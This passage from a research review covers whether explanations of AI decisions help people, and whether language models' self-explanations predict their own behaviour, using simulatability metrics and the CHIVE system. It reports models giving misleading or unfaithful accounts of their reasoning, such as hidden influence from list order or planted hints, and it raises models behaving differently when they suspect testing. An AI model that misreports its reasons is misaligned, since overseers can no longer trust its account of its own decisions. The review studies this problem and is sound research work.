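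Relying on doctors' views of explanations can also be risky. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) examines clinicians' opinions of explanations in predictive tools. It concludes that disagreement between explanations isn't necessarily a problem if they are consistent with clinicians' reasoning. This consistency may help clinicians accept a tool, but explanations that match a doctor's reasoning are also the most likely to make a wrong prediction seem correct.

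### Separating the four outcomes

An experiment can tell these outcomes apart only if it measures each one separately and has the right comparison.

| Outcome | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings | Ratings of other explanations |
| Understanding | Predictions of the model's output on new inputs, including ones it gets wrong | Predictions by people who saw the same examples without explanations |
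| Appropriate reliance | Acceptance of right advice and of wrong advice, counted separately | The same advice without explanations |
| Decision accuracy | Share of correct final decisions | People alone, the model alone, and people with unexplained advice |

Most of these experiments measured only two or three of the outcomes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured understanding, reliance and accuracy in the same people, and showed that understanding can improve without improving reliance or accuracy. But in their first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before estimating each price. If Buçinca and colleagues are right about mental effort, that step could change how people use the model. A safer design would test understanding and decisions in separate groups, or test understanding only after all the decisions.

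To measure reliance, researchers also need the model to make enough mistakes, and they need to know which recommendations are mistakes. Identifying mistakes is easy with photographs of meals but much harder with loans, because a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Where explanations have helped

Explanations improved decisions most clearly in Buçinca and colleagues' real task. People alone were right about 46% of the meals, people with unexplained recommendations about 68%, and people with explanations about 74%. The gain from 68% to 74% is evidence that explanations can improve decisions more than advice alone does. However, the system was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have done slightly better than the average person with an explanation.

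Bansal and colleagues' participants did outperform the model, but seeing its confidence was enough for this, without an explanation. Before paying for explanations, a lender could check whether its loan officers do just as well with a reliable confidence score. It could also have them make a preliminary decision before they see the model's advice. Buçinca and colleagues describe a study by Green and Chen in which people using a model's advice did best when they had to do this.

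The best results for understanding are LIME's 11-point gain on the income data, the smaller gain from counterfactuals in the alcohol experiment, and the success of the two-feature price formula. All three involved tables of familiar facts, such as age, weight or floor space. Hase and Bansal found no clear gain from any method on film reviews. Kuhl and colleagues report that, in a separate study with the alien game, players who got the closest counterfactuals did better than players who got no explanation.

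These results are encouraging for a small lender whose model has two features. But the participants in all of these experiments learned about a model or made decisions about someone or something else. None of the experiments tested whether a counterfactual helps a refused applicant get a loan later or overturn a mistaken refusal.

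## Do language models' explanations predict their behaviour?

When asked, language models can explain their own answers in ordinary words, and these self-explanations usually sound convincing whether or not they are true. Researchers can check a self-explanation by running the model again. They can ask the model what would have changed its answer, then make that change to see whether the answer changes, or they can test whether people who read the self-explanation get better at predicting the model's other answers.

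### Can a model say what would have changed its answer?

Suppose the small lender replaces its formula with a language model, and a refused applicant asks the model what income would have been enough. The model has to predict how it would answer an application it hasn't seen, because it can't look up its decision boundary.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models' counterfactual explanations of their own answers. They built three datasets small enough to run each model on every possible input, so they knew the nearest valid counterfactual for every case. In one dataset, the model judges from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible people. The other two datasets, about house prices and heart disease, have four features each. After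 the model answered, they asked it to revise the input so that the model would have given the other answer. To check validity, they ran the model on the revised input in a fresh conversation, where its first answer couldn't influence it.

When the researchers didn't ask for a small change, the models' counterfactuals were nearly always valid but changed far more than necessary. Those from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 were valid every time. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This tells the owner of a three-bedroom house almost nothing about how much their house would have to change for o3 to value it above $1.5 million.

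When models were asked for the smallest possible change, most of their changes were too small to alter the answer. On the income dataset, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, validity fell from 100% to about 40%. The table shows how close o3's counterfactuals came to the nearest valid one. Excess distance is the average extra distance among valid counterfactuals, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the two most different inputs in the dataset.

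| Dataset | Excess distance, any change | Exactly the nearest, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Exactly the nearest, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4.3% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

If the lender's language model behaved this way and an applicant needed an income of 60 for approval, the model might give the required income as 95, or give it as 50 and then refuse the applicant again once they earned that much.

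Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for the cause of the invalid counterfactuals and ruled out inconsistent answers. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals were invalid under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 picked the nearest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials. The researchers also read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, and found no attempt to predict its own answers. It wrote as if some other system made the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

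All seven models date from 2024 or 2025. Today's models are much more capable, but they may not do better at this task, because general ability had no clear relation to performance among these seven. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* gives more reason for optimism, although its ten models are also from older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The share of valid counterfactuals rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But the inputs were free text, so the nearest counterfactual was unknown, and the study can't show whether larger models also avoid unnecessary changes. When models had to name their reasons before editing the text, their edits became smaller and more often fell on passages that people had marked as evidence, but fewer of these edits changed the model's answer.

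*iFlip* (2026) lets a model revise its counterfactual several times, using feedback such as its confidence in the new answer and the words that influenced it most. This balanced validity and small changes better than three methods that make only one attempt. The model is then searching for a counterfactual, as methods that use gradients or trial and error do. The applicant can rely on the result because someone has tested it, whether or not the model could have predicted it.

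### Counterfactual simulatability

Most self-explanations don't name a changed input, so a single query can't show whether they are right, but they do lead readers to expect certain answers to other questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't eat pork. This explanation was factually correct but misleading about the model, because a reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, and it answered the opposite.

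Chen and colleagues call the property they want counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer given an explanation can predict the model's output on changed inputs. It develops the simulation tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. A language model first writes questions related to the explanation. People then decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one, and the researchers discard the questions for which it implies nothing. The rest give two scores:

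precision = share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

Suppose the lender's language model refuses the applicant and explains, "Two missed payments are too many at any income." A reader would expect it to refuse people with two missed payments and an income of 60, 80 or 100. If it refuses the first two and approves the third, two of the three predictions are correct, so precision is 2/3. The explanation implies nothing about people with one missed payment, so they don't count towards precision. Generality is higher when an explanation covers more varied cases. If only precision were measured, a model could score well by giving explanations that apply only to near copies of the original question.

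Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Explanations that the models wrote before answering did little better than ones they wrote afterwards. Precision can be used to detect bad explanations, because it dropped from 83% to 38% when a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen. It did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make their behaviour easier to predict.

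But precision doesn't show how much of the observer's success is due to the explanation. If the lender's model refuses 90% of applicants, an observer who always predicts refusal is right 90% of the time without reading anything.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by having the observer make every prediction twice. The observer, usually called the predictor, is another language model. It sees a case, the first model's answer and a changed case, and predicts the answer to the changed case. It then does the same with the first model's explanation. The researchers calculate

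Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations remove 30% of the predictor's errors. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same score, although it corrects three predictions in 100 instead of nine. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations made predictions worse.

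The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They used real cases as the changed cases instead of inventing them, and for six of the datasets these differed from the original in no more than two features. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models served as predictors.

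Self-explanations helped predictors anticipate every model's behaviour, with gains from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.1% with them. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but not among the most advanced models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score.

Some of this gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that any change to the case would matter. Without explanations, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a different answer in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. This fell to 18% with explanations. A reminder that most small changes make no difference might have had some of the same effect. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

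The average also hides misleading explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died both times. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, because the definition includes cases that all five predictors would have got wrong anyway.

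### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
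|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, other models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so a high gain is weak evidence that a model has reported something only it could know. The self-explanations may still be true, since models that give the same answer may often have similar reasons.

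The same pattern appears when the explanation is a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three small models questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24. But Llama 3's chains of thought also helped GPT-5 mini predict the other two models. They raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama 3 and by an average of 18 for the others, which means much of their content was about the passage rather than about Llama 3.

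Hong and Roth also turned feature attributions into sentences. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. When a language model rewrote the attribution as fluent prose, accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

The advantage of chains of thought may be specific to this task. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models' short explanations meant for users were more helpful than their chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

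### Can language models stand in for people?

Most of these predictors are language models, although self-explanations are supposed to help people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models. The 28 human participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that raise confidence this much with so little gain in accuracy could cause over-reliance.

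When two language models did the same task, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and about 15 for the stronger. The models could decline to guess, so some of this improvement may have come from guessing more often. They agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of predictions, while chance agreement would be about 50%. Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other on a similar task, but their participants had to pass an exam and follow strict rules about what an explanation implies.

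The results also depended on how Hong and Roth changed the question. Participants improved by 6 points when the new question included extra facts, and got slightly worse on questions written by GPT-3.5. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

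A language model can also predict another model's outputs well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on inputs chosen so that each classifier was wrong half the time. A language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they were given only the names of the classes, apparently because the texts that were hard for the classifier were also hard for them. Adding explanations made little difference to their scores.

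One way to prevent this is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues then created an explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label, and it beat every real method. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead warn the predictor that the model often makes mistakes. This warning may not be enough, since Poché and colleagues found that telling language models to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors, testing more cases that the model gets wrong, and always including a worthless explanation for comparison.

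### CHIVE

The tests so far use questions that researchers chose in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to explain surprising things that models do in ordinary use. Its four-step system, CHIVE, finds such behaviour and looks for its causes by editing the prompt, the text a user gives the model.

1. The system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
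2. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour in any response.
3. Opus then acts as an investigator. It edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments, and collects 30 new responses each time. Another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response, which shows how often the behaviour still occurs.
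4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the system discards weak investigations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly treated the first input as the upper limit of this range. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, and with the names "upper" and "lower", it occurred in about 57%. Removing the rest of the code made no difference. Gemma had relied on the names of the inputs, even though it usually described each step of the calculation correctly.

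Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results as ground truth, because the investigator's written explanation may be partly wrong or leave out a cause. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each describes an edit that the investigator had thought worth trying.

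### Tools that read a model's activations

The researchers first used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. In earlier research, all three had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

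A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each conversation with Gemma and estimated the probability that a claim was true, with or without a tool. Its score was how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B replaced Gemma or when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, scoring 0.654 instead of 0.793.

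The tools affected the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's channel on Twitch, a video site, and chose "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that the cause led to the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims.

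This is evidence against three particular tools when they are used only to read activations. Letting the predictor also change the activations and see what happened would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues then used CHIVE's results to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. They also tested whether the models could predict if removing a planted hint from a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", would change their answer. Before training, the smaller model almost always predicted that its answer would change, while the larger one almost always predicted that it wouldn't.

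After training, both models were much better at telling edits that mattered from edits that didn't. They improved on new conversations, on conversations from a different source, and on the hint questions, although they had not trained on any hints. When Hase and Potts trained models to write more predictive chains of thought, the gain was 35 points on questions with hints but only 2 on general questions, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The larger model still tended to answer no, and it recognized only 11% of the cases in which a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict on a moral question.

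The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations, so they may have learned to judge the text as an outsider would. To check, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on data about itself and on data about the other. Neither was better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it. This differs from Mayne, Kang and colleagues' finding that models' own explanations have a small advantage. The training data may have taught an outside model everything it needed, or the advantage may appear only on some tasks.

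Training models to write full explanations gave mixed results. On the hint questions, the larger model was correct 68% of the time about whether the hint had influenced it, up from 59%, while the smaller model did not improve. On new conversations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations named specific edits with confidence and were often wrong.

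### Why do the two studies disagree?

Before this training, the models' self-explanations did not help any of five predictors with CHIVE's claims. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had found that self-explanations helped for all 18 models they tested, including Qwen3-8B, whose explanations removed 29% of predictors' errors. Qwen3-8B's explanations were no help in CHIVE, so the choice of models can't be the only reason the two studies disagree.

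| | Mayne, Kang and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Yes-or-no decisions about cases described by a few features | Unexpected behaviour in responses to open-ended prompts |
| Changed inputs | Mostly real cases that differ in one or two features | Edits that test a suspected cause |
| What the predictor sees without the explanation | The case and the model's answer | The whole conversation, including the model's full response |
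| What it predicts | The new answer | Whether the behaviour becomes much more or less common |

How well an explanation predicts behaviour probably depends most on the type of behaviour. If a model judges heart disease from eight or nine listed facts, an explanation that names the two most important ones is easy to apply to another patient. CHIVE selects behaviour that seems odd, such as an error caused by the name of an input. A model that doesn't notice its error is unlikely to know what caused it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues' results also vary by task. The gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. When they tried two models on written questions about social stereotypes, the gains were 9% and 3%.

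The changed inputs also make CHIVE harder. Half of its claims are false but plausible, so a predictor has to pick the real cause from several plausible ones, and an explanation that lists them all doesn't help. The predictor also starts with more information, because the model's full response often contains some of its reasons.

Stronger predictors have less room to improve with explanations, and Karvonen and colleagues used stronger ones, up to Opus 4.8. But untrained self-explanations didn't help even their weakest predictor, Gemma 3 12B, so predictor strength can't be the whole reason.

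The two results are compatible if self-explanations are useful for routine decisions based on a few stated facts and much less useful for strange behaviour. If so, the lender could expect its language model's explanations to help predict ordinary refusals, but should trust them less when investigating a refusal that nobody can understand, which is when it would most want an explanation. Nobody has tested this directly by applying both sets of changed inputs to the same decisions.

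### Is prediction the same as faithfulness?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns the model's reasoning instead, and an explanation can meet one definition without meeting the other.

A wrong prediction can expose an unfaithful explanation. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test in which Qwen3-8B chose two television shows from a list of 14 and wrote a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought described the show as having been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who believed the chain of thought would have predicted that the move would make no difference.

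A correct prediction is weaker evidence than a failed one. Suppose the lender's language model decides by postcode but gives income as the reason, and rich and poor applicants live in different postcodes. The false explanation then predicts the right decision for most real applicants. Testing a poor applicant with a rich postcode could expose it, but such people may be rare in the lender's records. Using only realistic cases makes a test more relevant to ordinary applicants but can leave this kind of falsehood undetected. Prediction tests, like deletion tests, use only outputs, so they can't distinguish two models that give the same answers for different internal reasons.

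Faithful explanations can also fail to improve predictions. Chen and colleagues point out that a list of all a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict anything. An explanation also adds nothing if the predictor would have been right without it. Some models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues calculate that even a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would reach a gain of only 78%.

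Anyone who can run the model on a changed input can find out what it does without an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore accept that their test is only a substitute for the cases that matter most, where no simple edit would settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. They argue that a method that fails on the easier cases deserves less trust on the harder ones. Success on the easier cases may not carry over, because the models in these experiments had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say it is still unknown whether explanations that are faithful under these conditions would remain so if a model had something to hide.
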